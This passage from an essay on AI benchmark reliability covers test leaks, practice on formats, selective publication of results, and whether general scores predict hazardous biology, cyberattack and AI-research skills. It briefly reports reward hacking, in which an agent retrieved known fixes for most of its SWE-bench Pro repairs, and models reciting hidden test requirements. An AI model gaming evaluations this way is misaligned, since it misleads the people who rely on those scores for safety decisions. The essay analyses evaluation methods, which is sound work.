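ERNIE drops from first place to last, but this correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. The published scores imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the GSM8K problems it recited and 87% of those it didn't. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the figures are 99% and 97%. Recall may therefore have added only a few points, but it could have added much more if ERNIE also trained on problems it failed to recite word for word. The strict matching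 rule counted only 6% of HumanEval+ as leaked, even though HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests. Measuring the real inflation would take a set of new problems like GSM1k.

Leaks also affect agent tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores a model's work with hidden tests. While solving 63 of its tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden requirements that were missing from its instructions on nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though it could have learned these from music textbooks, which give standard ranges for each voice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. K3.1 kept following the old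 rule, which is harder to explain without a leak.

An agent can also find answers during the test. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix.

### Practice on the test's format

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses school arithmetic to illustrate the effect of practice. A model that has seen three arithmetic problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

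Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt don't consider such practice improper, but they show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first released in 2024) that it distorts comparisons between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of training computation. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, old and new models performed alike for the same computation, so the apparent progress had come from better preparation for the test. Most abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly at a certain model size also no longer looked sudden, because smaller models could do the tasks after fine-tuning. This fits the suggestion that older models do badly on ARC-AGI-2 because they haven't been trained on its puzzle format.

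A little practice can raise a score a lot because the model often has most of the ability already. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 models to 17 tasks by adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal state at each layer. The vector was the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions came from the original model's computation. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard fine-tuning method that trains far more parameters. They also took the changes that the standard method had learned and kept only the part that was the same for every input. This part preserved 92% of the gain when the task used a rule the model could already follow, such as copying the input, and 74% when it used an arbitrary rule that the model could learn only from the new data, such as a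 secret letter code.

The best controlled evidence on how far practice carries over comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded or altered versions of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
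|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), before training | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, after training on altered versions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP (short programs), before training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, after training on altered versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on altered versions of MuSR questions helped just as much with questions whose altered versions the model had never seen. The related benchmark didn't improve, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it both times, so it might have been too hard to show a gain. The gain on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, where it was even larger. On a third benchmark, which consists of logic puzzles, training on altered versions didn't help at all. The gains can therefore stay within one benchmark or spread to similar ones, and a developer would have to measure how far they spread.

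Such practice can easily happen by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every MBPP question and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data, but filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these passages.

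To estimate the effect of accidental practice, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed altered versions of half the MuSR questions into ordinary training data, with four versions of each question per 10,000 examples. In three models, accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than without the altered questions. The researchers consider this rate realistic, but they took it from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common online, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Together, the altered questions made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one benchmark.

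Writing original tasks doesn't prevent narrow practice either. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 software tasks from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. In the replication by *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could come from overfitting, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Zhang, Da and colleagues used people to check the difficulty of GSM1k, but nobody did this for the changed tasks in this comparison.

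### Giving every model the same practice

If uneven preparation makes benchmarks disagree, equal preparation should bring their model rankings closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, from six families, and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, on language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

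Each benchmark had training questions separate from its test questions. For every model and benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 50,000 of the training questions. They trained for five passes through the questions at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and gave it the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

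They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. If scores follow a bell curve, the tau values correspond to Spearman rank correlations of about 0.71 and 0.92. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was for Natural Questions Open, a benchmark of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first version of the study, from July 2025, found a similar overall rise, from 0.51 to 0.74.

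The extra training also strengthened the general factor. The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance in scores before the training and 86% after it. Much of the apparent specialization in ordinary benchmark surveys may therefore be uneven practice, at least among small open models.

Pretraining loss became a better proxy too. Its average tau with the benchmarks rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the kind of text used to measure loss. For base models, even the loss before any fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings afterward, with a tau of 0.78, but for models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

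The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs are easy to rank. Agreement would probably be lower among models of similar size. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also left out six benchmarks that had problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models not improving, which may have made the method look more reliable.

Equal preparation also changes what the test measures, from how well a model performs as released to how well it could perform after training for the task. That suits a company that plans to fine-tune a model. But a company that wants to use the model as released would lose relevant information, because better preparation for its task is an advantage.

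### The pelican test

Willison's prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so the model has to place every wheel and wing by coordinates. He meant the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but better models usually drew better pelicans. He describes the pelicans from October 2024 as junk, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, drew pictures good enough to use.

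On April 16, 2026, this loose match with model quality broke down. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) compared a compressed version of that small Qwen model, running on his laptop, with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen drew the bicycle frame correctly. Opus got it wrong, then got it wrong again at its highest reasoning setting. Willison very much doubts that the small model is more powerful or useful than Opus.

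He was slightly suspicious that Qwen's developers had trained for his test, so he used one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's picture again, partly because of a funny comment in its code. This is weak evidence that Qwen wasn't trained on pelicans specifically, since he compared one flamingo from each model and judged them by taste. Its developers may have trained it on drawing in general. Or the result could be an ordinary exception, since any single task depends partly on skills that general capability doesn't cover.

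The test still has some use. In September, Willison (2026) found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that GPT-6 Astra drew better pelicans at every reasoning setting than GPT-5.6 Sol's best one. Both models come from OpenAI, whereas the April reversal was between models from different developers, who may put very different amounts of effort into drawing.

Google clearly puts effort into SVG. Its announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro advertised better SVG animation, and Willison's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a promotional video with a pelican on a bicycle, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. In *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* (2026), Willison calls Google the only lab whose staff he knows to have worked on SVG specifically. Because Gemini's pelicans had been great for a while, he also gave Gemini 4 Carbon a harder prompt, asking for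 an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. He had first tried that prompt on Claude Fable 5.2 the day before.

### Have developers trained on pelicans?

Willison doubted that developers would train models to draw pelicans riding bicycles, mainly because they would get caught. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he said that he would test any suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. Castillo did this systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). He had seven models draw each of the 48 pairings of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, vehicle and action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

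The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 pairs. That alone doesn't rule out special training, because it may be one of the hardest pairs to draw. Castillo therefore fitted a regression that allows for difficulty. In symbols, the score of model $m$ for animal $a$ on vehicle $v$ is

$$y=\alpha_m+\beta_{av}+p_m P+b_m B+c_m PB+\text{error}$$

$P$ is 1 for pelicans and 0 for other animals, and $B$ is 1 for bicycles and 0 for other vehicles. $\alpha_m$ is how well the model draws overall, and $\beta_{av}$ is how easy the pair is for all models. $p_m$ and $b_m$ are the model's extra skill with pelicans and with bicycles, compared with the average model, and $c_m$ is any further boost when the two appear together. If a developer trained for Willison's prompt alone, its model should have a high $c_m$.

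No model had a significant boost on the pelican-bicycle pair. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.27 points better than expected on bicycles (p = 0.022), but with 21 such estimates, about one should pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The drawings didn't look memorized either. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters.

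The experiment could easily have missed a moderate boost. The 95% intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale, so a real boost of 0.6 would reach significance only about half the time. The boost would have to be almost 0.9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. One AI judge gave all the ratings, and Castillo didn't check how consistent it was.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind could not detect whether a model was trained on drawing in general. If such training raised a model's scores by one point on all 48 pairs, $\alpha_m$ would rise by one point and $c_m$ would stay at zero, exactly as if the model were more capable. The regression would also miss a boost on the pelican on a bicycle that all seven developers gave their models equally, because the pair would just appear easier. The pair's low rank makes a large shared boost unlikely.

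Castillo did not test either model from the April comparison. His results make training on the exact prompt a less likely explanation for Qwen's better pelican, but they don't show whether its developers trained it to draw. To find out, one could check whether the gap between its drawing and its performance on unrelated tasks is larger than in other models.

### Choosing which results to publish

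Selective publication inflates scores most on short tests, because chance has a large effect on their scores and they are easy to repeat. On the 20-question proxy discussed earlier, chance adds an error of about 10 points, so a developer that runs it ten times and publishes the best score would gain about 15 points on average. With 200 questions, the gain would be about 5 points. These figures assume new questions for each run. Repeating the same questions would produce a smaller gain.

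Choosing which benchmark results to publish has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 benchmarks, each with a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, and publishes only the five best results. Their average will be about 0.7 standard deviations above the average for all 20. Each published score could be accurate and reproducible, but together they would exaggerate the model's general capability.

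Developers can also choose the most favorable settings. In Willison's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents at the "high" reasoning setting. At the next setting up, its pelican cost 24 cents and rivaled those of the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon. Willison publishes the pictures from different settings with their costs, but someone who showed only the better picture would make Hydrogen look as good as Neon.

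A developer can even overfit to questions that never enter the training data. If it tests many versions of a model on the same held-out questions and keeps the highest scorer each time, the final version will suit those questions unusually well. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists such repeated testing as one way information about a test can reach a model.

Selection might therefore explain part of the drop on GSM1k for some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Suppose someone made 100 variants of a model, each of which solves 70% of problems like those in GSM8K's 1,319-question test set. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 3 points too high by luck alone.

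### Defenses and their costs

Private variants protect against leaked answers, but good ones take a lot of work to write. For GSM1k, people wrote 2,108 problems, and only 1,375 passed the checks on correctness and quality. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so keeping them private depends partly on trusting the developer. Publishing the questions ends their use as a private test, which is why Willison described his flamingo prompt as a test he was "burning". Private variants don't correct for training on the format, since a model trained on school arithmetic will also do better on new problems of that kind.

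Fresh questions are easier to produce for simple tasks. A program can write unlimited strings for a counting test, but a developer can use the same program to produce practice material. For harder subjects, a language model can write the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this approach and checked how often three leading models could guess parts of a question that they should know only if they had memorized it. The models guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks, but they still got some right, perhaps because the generated questions follow patterns. When a program only changes the numbers in a fixed set of problems, the new questions cover little of the subject, and practice on the old ones probably helps a model answer them much as it would help a person.

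A tester can detect narrow practice by comparing the proxy with sibling tasks, which are related tasks that developers are less likely to have trained for. Castillo did this with other animals and vehicles. His experiment cost about $80, and halving the width of its intervals would take about four times as many drawings, or $320. Siblings are hard to choose because practice on the proxy also improves scores on tasks that are too similar, while a gap between scores on very different tasks may be normal. For counting, Dai and Fan's object-tracking task is an obvious sibling, but OpenAI's models already differ widely in counting while tracking almost equally well. A new model that counted far but tracked poorly would therefore not be clear evidence of training for the counting test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one and choosing one on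 which the model scores well above chance. Siblings can't reveal training on the wider skill, because that raises their scores too.

Equal preparation, which means fine-tuning every model on the same training questions before the test, removes differences in how much the models have practiced instead of detecting them. It is the most expensive of these defenses, and for a five-minute proxy, fine-tuning would cost far more than the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt argue that fewer benchmarks would then be enough, since the benchmarks rank fine-tuned models so similarly. But many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. The method also doesn't fix leaked answers, because a model that has memorized the test questions will probably still know them after fine-tuning.

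None of these methods prevents developers from publishing only their best results. To prevent that, an independent tester has to choose the questions, settings and number of runs in advance and publish every result. Testers can afford to do this with a cheap proxy, but only for models they can access, which usually means after release.

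## Whether general scores predict hazardous skills

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They worried that a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on benchmarks that measure only general capability as progress on safety. One of the benchmarks they studied tested knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so their results also show how closely hazardous knowledge followed general capability in the models of early 2024.

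### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of common sense, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They standardized the scores on each benchmark and took the first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance. They used each model's position on that component as its capability score and calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

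The hazard test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues scored it so that knowing more counted as less safe, which made the correlations negative. The table reverses their sign.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
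| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the paper reports an average correlation of 0.68 between two ordinary capability benchmarks. But the table correlates a benchmark with a combined score, which is less noisy. If the component accounts for 71% of the variance, an ordinary benchmark should have a correlation of about 0.84 with it. The hazard tests therefore correlated with general capability about as strongly as the benchmarks used to define it.

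The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and a range that wide inflates correlations. Among models with 30% of the spread, the same relation would produce correlations of only 0.38 to 0.48. The tests also had much in common. MMLU, one of the 12 capability benchmarks, is multiple-choice like WMDP and includes questions on virology and computer security.

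A general score was a much worse guide to whether safeguards would hold. Ren and colleagues also measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their training to refuse harmful requests. For three kinds of attack, resistance had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 with the capability score, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, only the −0.43 correlation is statistically significant.

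### From biology questions to laboratory work

Knowing the answers to biology questions helps novices only if they can apply what they know. Two 2026 trials tested this, one on computers and the other in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding and agent tasks. Participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the participants weren't making full use of the models.

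The laboratory trial found no such advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models in the summer of 2025. About 5% of those with models completed the full series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. However, people with models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show manual skills, such as keeping samples sterile, that are hard to describe in words.

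These completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few completions, the result is compatible with anything from a large fall in the completion rate to nearly a threefold rise. It is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, though it is good evidence that they didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. We also can't infer much from it about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

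For novices using models from mid-2025, a high general score or a high score on a knowledge test would therefore have overstated the practical danger. The error may be smaller now, because GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI, while the best models of that summer scored about 150. Only a new trial could show whether that gain makes much difference in the laboratory.

### Filtered and specialized models

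Developers can also break the link between general capability and hazardous knowledge on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They still knew much less about it after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, so the filtering did more than hide the knowledge.

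Correlations measured on unfiltered models don't show when filtering has lowered a model's hazardous skills. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average in general capability. Given the correlation of 0.88 for biology, its expected score on hazardous biology is about 0.9 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of about 0.5. If filtering lowers its actual score to half a standard deviation below average, the prediction is off by almost three times the typical error.

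The general score overestimates the hazard here, which would at worst lead to an unnecessary evaluation. But a low score on the knowledge test can underestimate the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in their input, for example from a search tool. A test without search would make such a model look safer than it is for a user who has search. Their models were also small, and a much stronger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from what it still knew.

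Specialized biology models cause the more serious error. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. It can't answer the questions in a general benchmark, so a rule based on general scores would treat it as harmless or leave it out. Yet it can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences, which chatbots with high general scores were not built to do. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, so it models those viruses' sequences poorly. A specialized model's hazard therefore depends heavily on choices about its training data, which general scores don't measure.

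### Jumps in cyberattack skill

Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional ones. It fits these jointly with the general benchmarks, then estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales every specialized index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The Cyber ECI therefore can't show whether models have improved faster at cyberattack than in general over several years, but it can show a sudden jump in cyber capability.

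Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, was such a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the index, with about fifteen benchmarks, and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Being ahead of the cyber trend doesn't prove that a model is better at cyberattacks than its general score predicts, because its general capability may have jumped too.

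Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked about equal for a while, for two reasons that apply to any proxy. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Several benchmarks were also too close to their maximum scores to separate the released version from GPT-5.5. The difference became clear only on newer, harder tests.

Cyberattack skill also combines several abilities. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and the evidence that it has jumped is weaker. In May 2026, 21 organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to companies searching for flaws with its model, so much of the rise may have come from extra searching. In curl, a heavily checked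 code library, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

### The open-weight gap

If cyberattack skill followed general capability exactly, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would trail closed models by the same number of months in both. Measuring the gap in months avoids the scaling problem because it only requires finding when closed models first reached a given score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general gap with an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights, and it had grown by a day every day since. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a gap about twice as long in cyberattack skills, where the best open-weight model was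 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These figures suggest that open-weight models are worse at cyberattack than their general scores imply. But the figures are for different models, on different indexes, almost two months apart. Kimi's developer had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights when Barry's analysis came out in October.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also measured the gap, as has Epoch AI with its general index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful because it compares one model's general and cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattack.

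| Source | Open-weight models | General gap | Cyber gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Not measured |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 months | Not measured |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not measured | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not measured | 4–7 months |

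A general score would have underestimated GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattack. In CAISI's assessment, the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but on cyberattack it matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The choice of cyber tests may explain part of the disagreement. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by about four months on narrow tasks and about seven on long attacks through a simulated network, so an index with more long attacks would show a larger gap. The estimates are also uncertain. If a single model's lead over the trend can be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, a difference of two or three months between the general and cyber gaps isn't firm evidence in either direction.

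A model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. How many months a model is behind the leaders doesn't show whether it has reached that level.

### The hardest test network

The sharpest recent change in a hazardous skill was measured on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

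| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show how the public versions would do against a defended company. The error matters less for comparing the models if all three had the same extra access. Eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%.

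General scores can't have risen from zero to the maximum, but it isn't fair to compare them with success rates on long attacks in that way. A modest improvement at each step of a long attack can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as it can in a long answer that must be exactly right.

Tests with intermediate scores allow a better comparison. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports such scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Under the logistic curve behind the ECI, the capability gain needed to raise a score from $s_1$ to $s_2$ on a benchmark with slope $\alpha$ is

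$$\Delta C=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\ln\frac{s_2}{1-s_2}-\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}\right]$$

The slopes of Irregular's tests aren't known, so the last two columns give the gain in ECI points for a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI (0.21) and for one as shallow as WeirdML (0.08).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain needed if steep | Gain needed if shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 11 | 29 |
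| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 4 | 11 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 5 | 14 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 6 | 17 |

General capability probably rose by no more than about 8 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol was at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was about 8 points above GPT-5, or near 158, and GPT-6 Astra has 166. A gain of 8 points could explain three of the four rises if the tests are steep, but none if they are shallow. Cyberattack skill therefore seems to have risen faster than general capability, though how much faster depends on the slopes. The FrontierCyber figures are also noisy, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

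Other results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, from a company blog, reports that the model ranked last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents, but stood out on cyberattack. Someone who judged it by those two general tests would have underestimated its most dangerous skill. For a developer deciding which models to examine, underestimating a dangerous skill is a worse error than overestimating it.

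Cyber tests also have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known browser flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The old flaws may have appeared in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Both Astra models now succeed every time on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra took less than half the time and cost less than half as much.

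### Autonomous AI research

Evaluators worry that a model able to do AI research without people might speed up the development of more capable models. There is less evidence on whether general scores predict this skill than there is for biology or cyberattacks. The closest widely used measure is the METR time horizon, since some of its tasks involve machine learning.

General capability predicted the horizon well in the test by Ho and colleagues, with an R² of 0.85, but the prediction for a single model can still be far off. If the horizons of the models in such a sample have a standard deviation of two doublings, the typical error is about 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. A model with a predicted horizon of 10 hours could then easily have an actual horizon of 6 or 17 hours.

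The horizon also covers only part of research, because most of METR's tasks have a goal that a program can check. A researcher also has to decide which question to study and whether a surprising result is real. METR got useless evaluation designs from its models, which suggests that a general score overestimates what a model can do alone in this part of research.

For a company's own research, a general score could instead underestimate a model's usefulness. Much of that work is well-defined engineering, and a developer can train a model on its own code and tools, which no public benchmark covers. A general score could therefore fail to identify the model that would speed up its developer's research the most.

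## Using a cheap test to choose which models get a full safety evaluation

If an organization has more models than its evaluators can fully test, it can evaluate them in two stages. It first runs a cheap test, called a screen, on every model, then gives a full safety evaluation only to those that score above a cutoff. The screen has to clear enough harmless models to save work without clearing dangerous ones. It doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because the full evaluation does that.

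### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous capability that a full evaluation would find. The screen flags 9 of them, along with 18 of the 90 harmless models.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The dangerous model that the screen clears is a miss, and the 18 harmless models that it flags are false alarms. The screen's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless models it clears, is 80%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that are dangerous, is 9 of 27, or one third. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared models that are harmless, is 72 of 73, or 98.6%. This last figure is high partly because 90% of the models were harmless to begin with.

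If a full evaluation takes two weeks, the screen cuts the work from 200 weeks to 54. Whether this is worth one miss depends on how bad a miss is. Let $c$ be the cost of a full evaluation and $M$ the cost of a miss. A model with a probability $p$ of being dangerous should get a full evaluation if

$$p>\frac{c}{M}$$

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as running 1,000 unnecessary evaluations, the screen should clear a model only when its chance of being dangerous is below 0.1%. The average cleared model in the example has a 1.4% chance, so this screen would be far too lenient.

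The screen's predictive values also change as dangerous capabilities become more common. Suppose half of next year's 100 models have the capability, while the screen's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The screen would clear 45 models, 5 of them dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise from 1.4% to 11%.

Full evaluations miss things too. If they find 95% of the dangerous models they examine, the two stages together find only 86%.

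### Moving the cutoff

Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but increases false alarms. The table shows the trade-off for the same 100 models, assuming that the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Sensitivity | False alarms | Full evaluations | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| 90% | 18 | 27 | 1 |
| 95% | 28 | 38 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 52 | 62 | 0.1 |

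As sensitivity rises, preventing each additional miss takes more evaluations. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% takes 10 extra evaluations and prevents one miss. Raising it from 95% to 99% takes 24 extra evaluations and prevents 0.4 misses on average, or about 60 evaluations per miss. That is still worthwhile if a miss is as bad as running 1,000 extra evaluations.

A proxy can correlate strongly with a hazardous skill and still miss many dangerous models. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, both measures follow bell curves, and the top tenth of models on the hazardous skill are dangerous. If evaluators flag the top tenth of models on the proxy, they catch only 69% of the dangerous ones, and a model just below the cutoff has a 38% chance of being dangerous. To catch 90%, they have to flag the top 19%, and a model just below that cutoff still has a 13% chance of being dangerous. To catch 99%,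 they have to flag the top 36%.

General capability and hazardous knowledge correlate strongly mainly because the models compared range widely in capability, whereas screening errors happen among similar models near the threshold. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 from early 2024 would therefore not have justified exempting a model near the threshold from a full safety evaluation.

### How companies decide what to test

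The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a two-stage process. Staff first run automated tests with preset "indicator thresholds". If a model crosses one, they can follow up with "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, to check whether the model really has the capability. The process covers new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights.

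This approach worked for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first judged that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, then confirmed this with more evaluations. But Astra was an easy case, because any sensible rule would have sent OpenAI's strongest model for full testing.

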